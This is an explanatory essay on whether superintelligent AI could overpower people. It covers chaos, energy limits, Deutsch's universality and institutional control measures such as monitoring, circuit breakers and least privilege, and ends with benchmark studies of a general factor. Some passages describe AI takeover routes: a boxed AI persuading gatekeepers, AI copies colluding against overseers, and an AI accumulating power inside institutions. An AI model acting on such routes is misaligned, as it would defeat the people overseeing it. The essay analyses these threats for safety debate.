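In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces of nature and the position of everything in it, and so could know the future as certainly as the past. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for AI Impacts, argues that even an AI with unlimited computing power could not come close to this. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so even a nearly perfect description of the present soon becomes useless for predicting the future.

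If an error starts at size *e* and doubles every *d* days, it is *e* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* days. A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some larger size *E*, so it lasts for:

*T* = *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*)

If errors double every two days, making the first measurement a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20 days. Making it a million times more accurate extends it by only about 40. The gains are smaller for real weather, because errors in small details such as individual clouds grow much faster than errors in large storms. Heninger and Johnson write that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on past weather for the same place. They note that short-range forecasts have improved at a roughly steady rate, and guess that this is because computing power has grown exponentially while the problem has become exponentially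 harder.

AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* gives a smaller example. Each time a pinball hits one of the round disks on the table, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk. At that rate, someone who knew the ball's starting position to a tenth of a millimetre could no longer predict its path after three or four bounces. Making the launch a million times more precise would add only eight or nine predictable bounces.

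Still, a player who can predict 12 bounces has a large advantage over one who can predict three. Good players don't need to predict even that many, because they watch the ball and use the flippers to correct its path.

Recent hurricane forecasts show how much predictions can improve before they reach a limit of this kind. Google DeepMind's AI models can predict a hurricane's path about a day further ahead than earlier models, with the same accuracy. Hurricanes are part of the chaotic atmosphere that Heninger and Johnson discuss, so the older models had evidently not reached the limit. An extra day is very useful to a town that has to evacuate, but it is a modest gain compared with Laplace's vision. Nobody can yet predict where a particular hurricane will be in two months.

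#### Predicting and manipulating people

Chaos could protect people more directly if it makes their behaviour unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave in either a chaotic or an orderly way. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict, which would make precise, long-term manipulation harder.

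This counts against stories like the one in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation. The change sets off a chain of events that the AI has fully planned but that is too complicated for any human to follow. If conversations are chaotic like pinball, no intelligence could plan that far ahead.

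Ordinary persuasion requires much less than detailed prediction of a person's behavior. A fraudster needs to know how to respond to what a victim says, but doesn't need to predict it days ahead. Yudkowsky had no model of his gatekeepers' neurons when he persuaded three of the five to let him out of the box. An AI that talks to millions of people could also benefit from predicting their average behavior, as an insurance company does.

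*chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that the argument from chaos would prove too much. Chaos also limits people's plans, yet people plan well enough to build cities and win wars. Chaos would protect them from a superintelligence only if they had already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world. Anyone who expects science to keep making progress will find that hard to believe.

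The reply adds that people can sometimes control a system they cannot predict. A double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another) can swing chaotically, but rapid vibration will hold it upright. A commenter in the forum discussion of *superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that a capable AI asked for plans would choose ones that don't rely on predicting the unpredictable. Someone breaking into a bank's computers, for example, doesn't need to know next month's weather.

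### Energy and the limits of computing

Even a mind that never ran an experiment would use energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always releases some heat. The least energy needed to erase one bit, a single 0 or 1, is:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the result is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. No ordinary computer at that temperature can erase a bit with less energy, however intelligent its designer is.

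The human brain runs on about 20 watts. At Landauer's limit, that power could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. By a high-end estimate, the brain's connections carry very roughly 10¹⁵ signals a second, so the limit would allow about seven million erased bits per signal. Even if each signal did as much work as erasing a thousand bits, the brain would be using about 7,000 times the minimum energy.

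This comparison is crude, because nobody knows exactly how much computing a signal in the brain does. But it gives no sign that human brains are close to the most that physics allows. Landauer's limit also applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erased nothing could in principle use less energy.

Present chips are nowhere near the limit, and engineers may never get close to it, but they don't have to, because a data centre can use far more power than a brain. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on food, whereas a data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. A fixed energy supply does rule out intelligence that grows forever, and a company that wants more computing power has to build power stations as well as chips, which takes time and happens on a scale large enough for other people to notice.

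Chaos could also greatly increase the computing power needed for one route to superintelligence. Aaronson's sped-up Einstein relied on a computer that simulates a brain neuron by neuron. Heninger and Johnson warn that if neurons amplify tiny disturbances, a simple model of each neuron may not be enough. The simulation might then have to represent individual proteins, or even atoms, which could be impossible on an ordinary computer. A simulated Einstein would only need to have thoughts as good as the real one's, not identical ones. But Heninger and Johnson point out that some chaotic systems change their typical behaviour unpredictably, and for these even a realistic imitation may be impossible.

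They treat brain simulation as an upper bound on how hard it would be to build general AI, since developers would need to simulate a brain only if every other approach failed. The AI systems of 2026 write software and prove theorems without copying a brain, so chaos in neurons has not stopped developers from reaching those abilities.

### Deutsch's universal minds

Bostrom allows that a superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above beetles, but Deutsch denies that any mind could be that far above us. His argument starts from Turing's discovery that one machine, given the right program and enough time and memory, can carry out any computation that any other computer can. Deutsch extended this to physical objects, arguing that such a machine could also simulate any of them. A brain is a physical object, so some program could do whatever it does, and artificial general intelligence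 (AGI), a machine that can think about anything people can, must be possible.

The same reasoning limits AGI. People could, in principle, perform any computation that a silicon computer can, given enough time and paper. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that people may be unable to grasp some aspects of reality, just as a chimpanzee cannot understand quantum theory. In a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* quoted in *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, Deutsch replies that if people lack only speed and memory, computers can supply both. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch considers whether aliens might have brain hardware for ideas that people can't have. He answers that such hardware could only be another computer, so it would not put those ideas beyond human understanding.

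Deutsch holds that people are "universal explainers" who can understand anything that anyone can. A commenter in the forum discussion of *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* objects that computing something is different from understanding it. With an infinite notebook and infinite time, the commenter could calculate a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast, and still not make sense of the answer. So even if people can carry out any computation, concluding that they can understand any idea requires a further argument about what understanding is.

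#### What universality implies for control

If Deutsch is right, people could in principle follow any plan a superintelligence made, and the comparison with beetles would be wrong. But to control the AI, they would have to understand its plans in time to act on them. If an AI thinks 1,000 times faster than a person, that person might need almost three years to work through its ideas from a single day. Similarly, a chess player can study a lost game for a month and finally understand every move, but by then it is too late to change the result.

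Universality helps most when checking an answer takes much less time than finding it. Mathematicians can use a simple program to check a proof that took an AI weeks to discover, but nobody has such a program for checking a company's strategy or a new law.

Deutsch's own writing about AGI also suggests that minds with equal potential can achieve very unequal results. In an essay for the collection *Possible Minds*, Deutsch (2019) argues that early humans used their ability to think mostly for imitation. He says they would have made rapid progress if they had commonly used it for anything else. If minds that could in principle explain anything explained very little for most of their history, universality alone does not guarantee that people would keep up with an AI.

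Deutsch is sceptical of AI doom, but in the podcast with Pinker he also denies that people could keep an AGI obedient. He says that nobody looking for a way to generate plenty of electricity in 1900 would have thought of the uranium atom, and a machine that could not think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. He concludes that designers can't rule out ideas in advance, because a creative machine may need them. Pinker replies that designers could leave the machine's knowledge unlimited and still fix its goals, as someone sets a thermostat. Deutsch answers that creativity and obedience are incompatible, because a creative mind has to choose between competing approaches, such as steam and solar power, and so needs values that it can change.

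This claim goes too far, at least for obedience in the everyday sense. Scientists at a company can be highly creative about an assigned problem and still stop when their manager cancels the project. AI systems also now produce original mathematics on request. Deutsch did not regard ChatGPT as creative and compared it to a calculator that displays a number nobody has seen before, but that comparison is hard to apply to a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem.

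If Deutsch were right about changing values, control would be harder than Pinker expects, because developers could give an AGI exactly the goals they wanted and it might later revise them. Deutsch thinks AGIs would be people with rights, that forcing them to work would be slavery, and that the most plausible route to disaster is a slave revolt. He would bring them up as members of society who share in its traditions of criticism. He notes that perhaps one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to civilisation.

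That figure is encouraging about children, but they grow up separately, so one dangerous child is little evidence about the next. AGIs would differ because a company can make a million copies of one AI, and if the original is dangerous, the copies probably are too. Pinker would avoid the problem by building AI as tools rather than independent agents, but companies are already building agents.

### Advantage without omniscience

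Chaos and Landauer's limit rule out a mind that knows everything or computes without using energy. Neither comes close to showing that people are already near the limit of what physics allows. Both also apply to people, so an AI would only have to be better than its opponents to take control.

Experiments and supply chains limit how fast a dangerous AI could act, which could give people months or years to respond. The extra time would help only if people noticed the danger and could still act on it. Universality offers hope that people could eventually understand what the AI was doing, but this also depends on having enough time.

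Physical bottlenecks favor whoever already has the laboratories, chip factories and power stations, because they can work while a newcomer is still building its own. At present, people have all of them. An AI could overcome that advantage slowly by building its own, or much faster if people let it run theirs.

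## The view that people and institutions can keep control

Some critics expect AI to become very capable but think people can keep control of it by deciding how much of their equipment it runs. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), is the best-known version of this view. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" even though both changed the world. They see AI as a tool that people can and should control, and argue that controlling it requires neither drastic laws nor technical breakthroughs. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, but describe this only as the median outcome and don't estimate its probability.

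### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think people should worry about an AI's power, meaning its ability to modify its environment, rather than its intelligence. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shows how easily people confuse the two. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across many domains, Patel writes, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin's power depended on millions of people carrying out his orders, and a machine would not have that obedience merely because it reasoned better than everyone else.

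However, Stalin began as a party official with a dull administrative job, and used it to appoint allies until he controlled the party. Intelligence can help someone gain power, especially someone already inside an institution. An AI that drafts a ministry's policies or manages a company's staff would be in that position.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to comparing AI with an unaided person. They think human ability includes tools and organisations, so it rises as the tools improve. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. The economist Glen Weyl goes further and says that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, as a collective system rather than a single machine (Harvard Gazette, *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence*, 2025).

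A team of people and AI can beat AI alone only while the people contribute something. In chess, a person and a program together could once beat the best programs, but now the person would mostly add mistakes. The comparison also assumes that the AI on the team is trying to help, which people who worry about alignment doubt.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider chess unusual because sheer calculation gives a decisive advantage. They argue that in many other tasks, chance matters so much that people are already close to the best possible performance. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

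*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that there is no reason to put the limit on forecasting at the human level. In 1980, professional pundits might have seemed the best possible forecasters. Since then, the psychologist Philip Tetlock has identified "superforecasters" who do better, and forecasting websites have found good ways to combine many people's estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that such gains come from tools and training, which people will keep using. Their prediction about persuasion matters more for control, since most safeguards depend on people.

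### The steps between capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a long causal chain between an AI's capabilities and its effects on society. Suppose a laboratory trains a model that can diagnose diseases. A company then builds it into a product, and doctors learn to use the product. Finally, hospitals change their staffing and governments change the law to let the product treat patients without a doctor.

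The model may be equally capable throughout, but it has little power over patients until the last step. Narayanan and Kapoor would break the chain at these later steps, because they think risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its design. For example, it can't give itself a medical licence by rewriting its code. People who expect to lose control usually doubt that anyone could keep a very capable AI from gaining power, so they focus on its goals.

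Institutions can have good reasons to be slow. The software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey in which about 12% of American doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. AI Futures Project cites another study, in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says this has mostly happened without their hospitals deciding on it.

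Both figures are now old, and neither measures power directly. A doctor who asks an AI for a second opinion can ignore it. But if doctors nearly always followed its advice, the AI would have much of the power over patients, even though no institution had decided to give it any.

The argument from slow adoption is weakest inside AI companies, which can start using a new model as soon as they have trained it. Anthropic said its model Claude was already writing over 90% of the company's code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes capable of repeated self-improvement. They still expect obstacles outside the companies to prevent such self-improvement from leading to superintelligence.

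### Control between full supervision and none

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this doesn't even look particularly hard. They reject two extremes. If a person has to approve every action, that person will either become a rubber stamp or slow the system down so much that a less safe rival wins. At the other extreme, people leave all safety decisions to the AI. Many methods lie in between:

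- auditing, in which inspectors test a system before its release and at intervals afterwards
- monitoring, which lets a person step in when the system behaves unexpectedly
- circuit breakers, which stop the system automatically when it crosses a set limit
- least privilege, which means giving the system only the access it needs for its task.

A company that uses AI to pay its bills could combine all four. It could let the AI read invoices but not change a supplier's bank details, and automatically block any payment above £10,000. These measures would work whatever the AI's goals were, as long as it could not get around them.

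*Framework for a Hypercapable World* applies similar thinking to superintelligent-level AI. Institutions already manage huge projects by dividing up authority. Planning teams propose options, decision-makers choose between them, and other units carry out limited tasks on fixed budgets while monitors look for problems. AI systems could do much of this work without any one of them controlling the whole project. But the arrangement would fail if the systems cooperated against the people in charge, a particular danger if they are all copies of one model.

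AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are useful while AI is close to human level, partly because they give people time to find better methods. It compares relying on them once AI is well past that level to defending against Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency, with a good password. A password stops ordinary criminals, but a determined intelligence agency will find another way in. Spy agencies therefore combine computer security with checks on whether their staff are loyal, which is their equivalent of alignment.

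Mossad is dangerous partly because it has agents, money and a state behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop AI from getting resources like these. The comparison therefore fits an AI that already has a great deal of power better than one that has only its intelligence.

### LeCun's designed objectives

Yann LeCun bases his case for control more on an AI's goals than on limits to its power. He has long argued that intelligence does not create a desire to dominate, and says that even among people, those who seek power are often not the most intelligent. Engineers choose an AI's objectives, so he believes they can design it to obey.

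In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun proposed a system that predicts the result of each plan it considers and gives that result a cost. Some costs measure progress on the task. Others act as guardrails, which the system cannot change. It then chooses the plan with the lowest total:

total cost = task cost + guardrail costs

Suppose a delivery robot chooses the route with the fewest points, counting one point for each minute of travel and 1,000 for each person it predicts it would injure. A ten-minute route that would injure two people scores 2,010 points and a safe fifteen-minute route scores 15, so the robot takes the safe route.

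In 2025, when Hinton proposed giving AI maternal instincts, LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own idea. He named empathy and submission to humans as the main guardrails, and compared them to animal instincts.

A system with the right guardrails would have no reason to resist its operators, but the right guardrails are hard to write. If the robot doesn't recognise two people in carnival costumes as people, it will calculate a penalty of only 10 points for the ten-minute route and take it. A more capable planner considers more routes, so it is more likely to find one that the guardrails score wrongly.

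LeCun expects engineers to correct such faults gradually, as they did with jet engines. This can work as long as people survive each failure and can then change the design. The proposal also cannot protect people from AI that companies build in other ways. LeCun does not think language models have guardrails of this kind, and he left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that would pursue a different approach.

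### Faster progress and resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the case for institutions while expecting AI to keep improving quickly. They announced a research organisation, STABL, that will measure how close AI is to automating AI research. Their first tests suggest AI cannot yet do open-ended research, since expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers AI agents produced. They take the possibility of automated AI research seriously, but still think human and organisational change will set the pace at which AI transforms society.

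Kapoor and colleagues place responses to AI on a chart with two axes: how seriously people take AI's potential, and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. People who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle are in one corner, and people who want to protect existing institutions from change are in the opposite corner. Kapoor and colleagues take both the potential and the obstacles seriously, and want institutions to reform.

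In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether simulations or better regulation could speed up testing. Faster testing is in tension with the earlier essay, because slow institutions also give people time to notice a dangerous system. A reform could speed up useful drugs without weakening control, but not if regulators saved time by checking less.

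Kapoor and colleagues treat alignment as only one of many defences. They say the most neglected is resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. If a hospital's doctors keep up their skills, for example, it can stop using an AI it no longer trusts. This kind of resilience would help with the problem of people having the right to take decisions back from AI but no longer knowing how to make them. Resilience would be much less useful against a sudden takeover, because people might not get the chance to recover.

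### Competition and the pace of institutions

Many safety researchers reply that competition rewards whoever removes people from decisions first. AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive users of AI will set the pace, however careful hospitals are. In July 2025, for instance, the social network X released an update to its chatbot Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took Grok down, and millions of people went on using it after it returned. The company still had control because it could switch Grok off, but the risk of embarrassment had not made it careful enough beforehand.

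The AI Futures Project is most concerned about AI companies, governments and armed forces, because these could gain the most from moving quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that arms races differ between sectors, and that regulators should deal with each one separately. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. People near a power station would suffer from an accident, and public opposition severely held back the industry in many countries. Competition can also reward safety when customers and regulators see the accidents. But these points give little reassurance about military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor exclude from their argument, or about work inside AI companies that outsiders never see.

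Institutions may also be too slow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses this as a gap at time *t*:

*G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*)

Here *C*_AI stands for the things AI systems can do that have serious consequences, and *C*_control for the combined ability of developers, governments and others to understand, limit and interrupt those systems. The gap grows whenever AI's capabilities increase faster than people's means of control. The formula is only schematic, and a growing gap does not prove that control is inadequate, because AI systems could gain capabilities faster than controls improve and still be unable to overcome those controls.

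Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions adopt new technology slowly. They give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. But institutions this slow would also struggle to respond to companies that adopt AI immediately. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) adds that AI would not be similar to past technologies just because its effects arrived gradually at first.

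*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that individuals and groups can lose varying degrees of control because of AI much less capable than superintelligence, and that this has long been possible. Slow progress towards superintelligence would therefore not be enough to keep people in charge.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In late November 2026, a public dispute broke out over whether people should voluntarily give up decisions to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. They reason that once AI is clearly better than people at preventing disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep making those decisions themselves. Supporters such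 as AI Impacts cite self-driving cars as an example.

Mills also listed earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic, which told Axios that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

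Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek, 2026). Mills reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) that Amodei opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The Straits Times noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

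The two accounts are partly compatible, because Axios had described handing over *some* decisions and Amodei was rejecting government by AI. But handing over many tasks can amount to handing over government. If an AI's task is to decide which patients get an ambulance first, the rule it follows is public policy. A city could keep control by setting that rule itself and staying able to run the service without the AI.

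Autonomous weapons are a harder case. By Amodei's reasoning, a democracy might have to remove people from decisions because an enemy had already done so. This is the safety researchers' argument about competition. But some AI leaders privately fear that talk of handing decisions to AI will increase public opposition to it. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, has already argued that God gave dominion over the Earth to people, not robots. Narayanan and Kapoor's view depends on such political pressure having an effect.

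Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. If that is true, their public support for human control is weak evidence that people will keep control.

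## Whether abilities rise together in people, animals and AI systems

People could more easily keep an AI from gaining power if they knew which of its abilities tend to develop together. Alexander told Pinker that abilities are correlated in people, other animals and AI systems, and researchers have collected data on all three.

### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. He proposed that a general factor, *g*, influenced performance on all of them. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores are related. It is 1 if the scores rise together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises.

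Suppose a class takes three tests, and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Puzzles | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Principal component analysis finds the weighted total of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variance, a measure of how much the pupils differ. This total is the first component. Here it gives the three tests equal weight. Each row of the table adds up to 2 and there are three tests, so the first component captures two thirds of the variance. If the tests were unrelated, it would capture only one third. For *k* tests that all correlate at *r*, the share is:

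(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

Ten tests that all correlate with each other at 0.5 give a share of 55%. The share is therefore mostly another way of stating the average correlation, though it tends to be higher with fewer tests.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically captures 40% to 60% of the variance in people. Different sets of tests produce nearly the same *g*, with correlations above 0.95, and *g* predicts education, health and performance at work well. But the remaining variance leaves plenty of room for individual strengths and weaknesses. Many psychologists accept a hierarchy with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge below it, and narrow skills at the bottom.

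### Why one factor need not mean one cause

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can correlate without any general ability. If the mind contains 100 small, independent processes and each test uses 50 of them at random, any two tests will share about 25. That is half of what each test uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. The first component of three such tests will capture about two thirds of the variance, just as it did for the class, even though no single process causes the correlations.

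Abilities may also help each other grow, an idea psychologists call mutualism. A child who reads well, for example, learns more words, which makes reading easier.

Krakauer therefore distinguishes "psychometric *g*", the statistical pattern, from "psychological *g*", a single capacity that causes it. In his comparison with horsepower, Pinker accepts the pattern without assuming a single cause.

Alexander's argument doesn't need a single cause either. If training improved ten of Thomson's 100 processes, each test would use about five of those ten, so scores would rise on nearly every test. But the correlations describe differences between people, not what happens when one person learns something. Someone who practises arithmetic every day for a year won't necessarily gain a larger vocabulary. Researchers have to study the training itself to find out whether training an AI in one skill improves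 its others.

### Evidence from animals

Alexander cites two studies of animals. In 2011 Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland compared 62 primate species by counting published reports of five kinds of behaviour: innovation, learning from others, tool use, deception, and getting at hidden or protected food. Species with many reports of one behaviour tended to have many reports of the others. A score combining all five was also higher in species with larger brains and in those that learned well in captivity.

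Counts like these depend on how much scientists study each species. They have watched chimpanzees far more than most monkeys, so they have had more chances to see chimpanzees do something clever. Reader and colleagues corrected for this, but a few exceptional groups can still have a large effect on a correlation. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* describes earlier work by Reader and Laland in which three groups (chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchin monkeys) made up 96% of recorded cases of primate tool use. Even after correction for research effort, their rates were two to five standard deviations above the primate average. A general factor might therefore separate these groups from other primates much better than it ranks the rest.

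In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues gave two tests of self-control to 36 species of mammals and birds. In one, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder, then had to do the same with a transparent cylinder instead of grabbing at the food it could see. Species with larger brains generally did better. Alexander says this study found something similar to the primate result in birds. But two tests of self-control can't show that abilities in general rise together.

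Other evidence counts against a single factor across species. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes an experiment in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on physical problems, but the children did far better on social ones. If the children's advantage were in general intelligence, they should have been ahead on both. The paper also reports that ravens matched great apes in both areas, despite having much smaller brains. Alexander suggests that intelligence may depend on the number of neurons, which could help explain the ravens' results, because birds pack neurons tightly.

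All these studies compare species. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009) instead compared individual cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. It found a general factor, but that factor accounted for only a small part of the variation in performance on each task.

Comparing language models with each other is somewhat like comparing individual tamarins, because the models share much of their design. Comparing a person with a machine is more like comparing two species, and Herrmann's results show that one species can match another in some abilities and be well ahead in others.

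### One factor in benchmark scores

Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of tasks) as a test. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes the first attempts. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues studied 29 language models and found three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. A year later David Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied 591 models and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems.

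Later studies have also mostly found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that it accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found a figure of almost 70%, with evidence for up to two further factors. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative domains, including storytelling, and found that one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance.

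Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a public leaderboard from July 2026 with results on all 12 benchmarks for 96 model versions, some of them the same model with different settings. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. The first component captured 79% of the variance, close to the 81% expected if every pair of benchmarks were equally correlated. The second component was no larger than random data of the same size would produce, so by the usual test there was only one factor.

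The number of factors also depends on the rule for counting them. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) analysed 60 models on 44 benchmarks, and Zhu reports that it found eight factors using a less strict rule. Zhu therefore also tested whether extra factors help to predict a model's result on one of four benchmarks of professional and agent work from its results on the other 11. A simple average of those results accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. However, three factors did worse than the average with a different family of prediction methods, which fitted the data less well. A single number thus captures most of the information in these scores, but probably not all of it.

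These shares are higher than the 40% to 60% typical of people. This doesn't show that AI has a more unified intelligence, because the tests differ and because AI systems, unlike people, are designed to outperform the previous year's systems.

### Why the scores rise together

Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between AI models' scores on different benchmarks. The correlation was almost as high between benchmarks in different subjects (0.68) as between those in the same subject (0.79). But Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will come out in the same order on almost any test. Release dates could therefore create a correlation the way age does in children. Among children aged five to fifteen, the tallest are generally the best readers because height and reading ability both increase with age, and the correlation would nearly vanish if all the children were ten.

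Krakauer checked this with 19 models and five benchmarks by subtracting the scores predicted from each model's release date. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so most of the pattern remained. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the main factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 75% to 60%. The second result is very uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 33 percentage points to a small rise.

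Removing the effect of release date makes sense for a company choosing between two new models, because it wants to know how models of the same age differ. The effect should stay in when the question is whether AI's abilities have risen together over the years, because newer models really are better.

Kearns examined size instead of date, using 4,395 models and 19 kinds of reasoning task. One general factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and size, measured by the number of adjustable values in a model's network, explained nearly half of that factor's variation. Adjusting for size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size, and proposes a statistical model that takes size into account and splits the general factor into three main ones, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance.

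That conclusion is too strong. The new model also assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises. When Kearns kept the curve but left size out, the shares were almost identical, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve was mainly responsible for splitting the factor. An average correlation of 0.48 is also substantial, about the same as in the class with three tests. And if size improves performance on nearly everything, it is one reason abilities rise together. Developers can make models larger, so this would support Alexander.

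Models also learn from much the same internet text, and companies train them with popular benchmarks in mind. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability requires separate work, and scores rise together only because customers want models that can do everything and developers do all that work.

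Benchmark scores would look much the same under either view, but Epoch AI found a small clue in its own data. The first component captured about half the variance. Models that scored high on a much weaker second component were good at acting as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents. This suggests that some abilities improve only when a developer works on them. But the second component was barely distinguishable from noise, and Epoch AI treats it as weak evidence for the contingent view.

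Alexander leans towards the deep view. He writes that the models best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in those skills. He bases this on a comparison of model generations from GPT-2 to GPT-6. That comparison alone cannot settle the matter, because later models had more of every kind of training.

Whether abilities rise together affects how hard AI would be to control. If improving one ability generally improves others, a company that trained a model only to do better physics might also make it better at deception. If abilities instead depend on what is specifically trained, the model would learn to deceive well only if its training rewarded deception or something close to it. Developers would then have more choice about which abilities to create, though they already choose to train models in programming, which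 is most of what hacking requires.

#### Signs of specialisation

Limited recent evidence suggests that models are becoming more specialised. Krakauer found that the first component's share of the variance across four benchmarks fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when companies introduced models that reason at length before answering. The later group had only four models, far too few to establish a trend.

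Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the five-benchmark scores. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative and the average of all ten was −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. But subtracting a general factor itself produces negative correlations. If *k* tests all correlate equally, what remains correlates at −1/(*k* − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests, so the average is not evidence of specialisation. The differences between pairs are more informative. After the subtraction, results on a set of competition mathematics problems and a set of advanced science questions still correlated at 0.59, so models that were unusually good at one for their general level tended to be unusually good at the other.

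*A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) avoids this problem by estimating general capability from a separate group of tests. It finds that general capability accounts for about half of the agreement between benchmarks of physical and spatial understanding. Among models of equal general capability, those better at spatial reasoning in videos tended to be worse at comparing several images, with a correlation of −0.36. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), most academic subjects stayed close to a general trait, while mathematics and physics departed from it most clearly.

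So there is a large general factor, but there are also real differences between models. A model's overall ability helps predict its score on a new test, but is less useful for predicting whether it will beat a similar model on that test.

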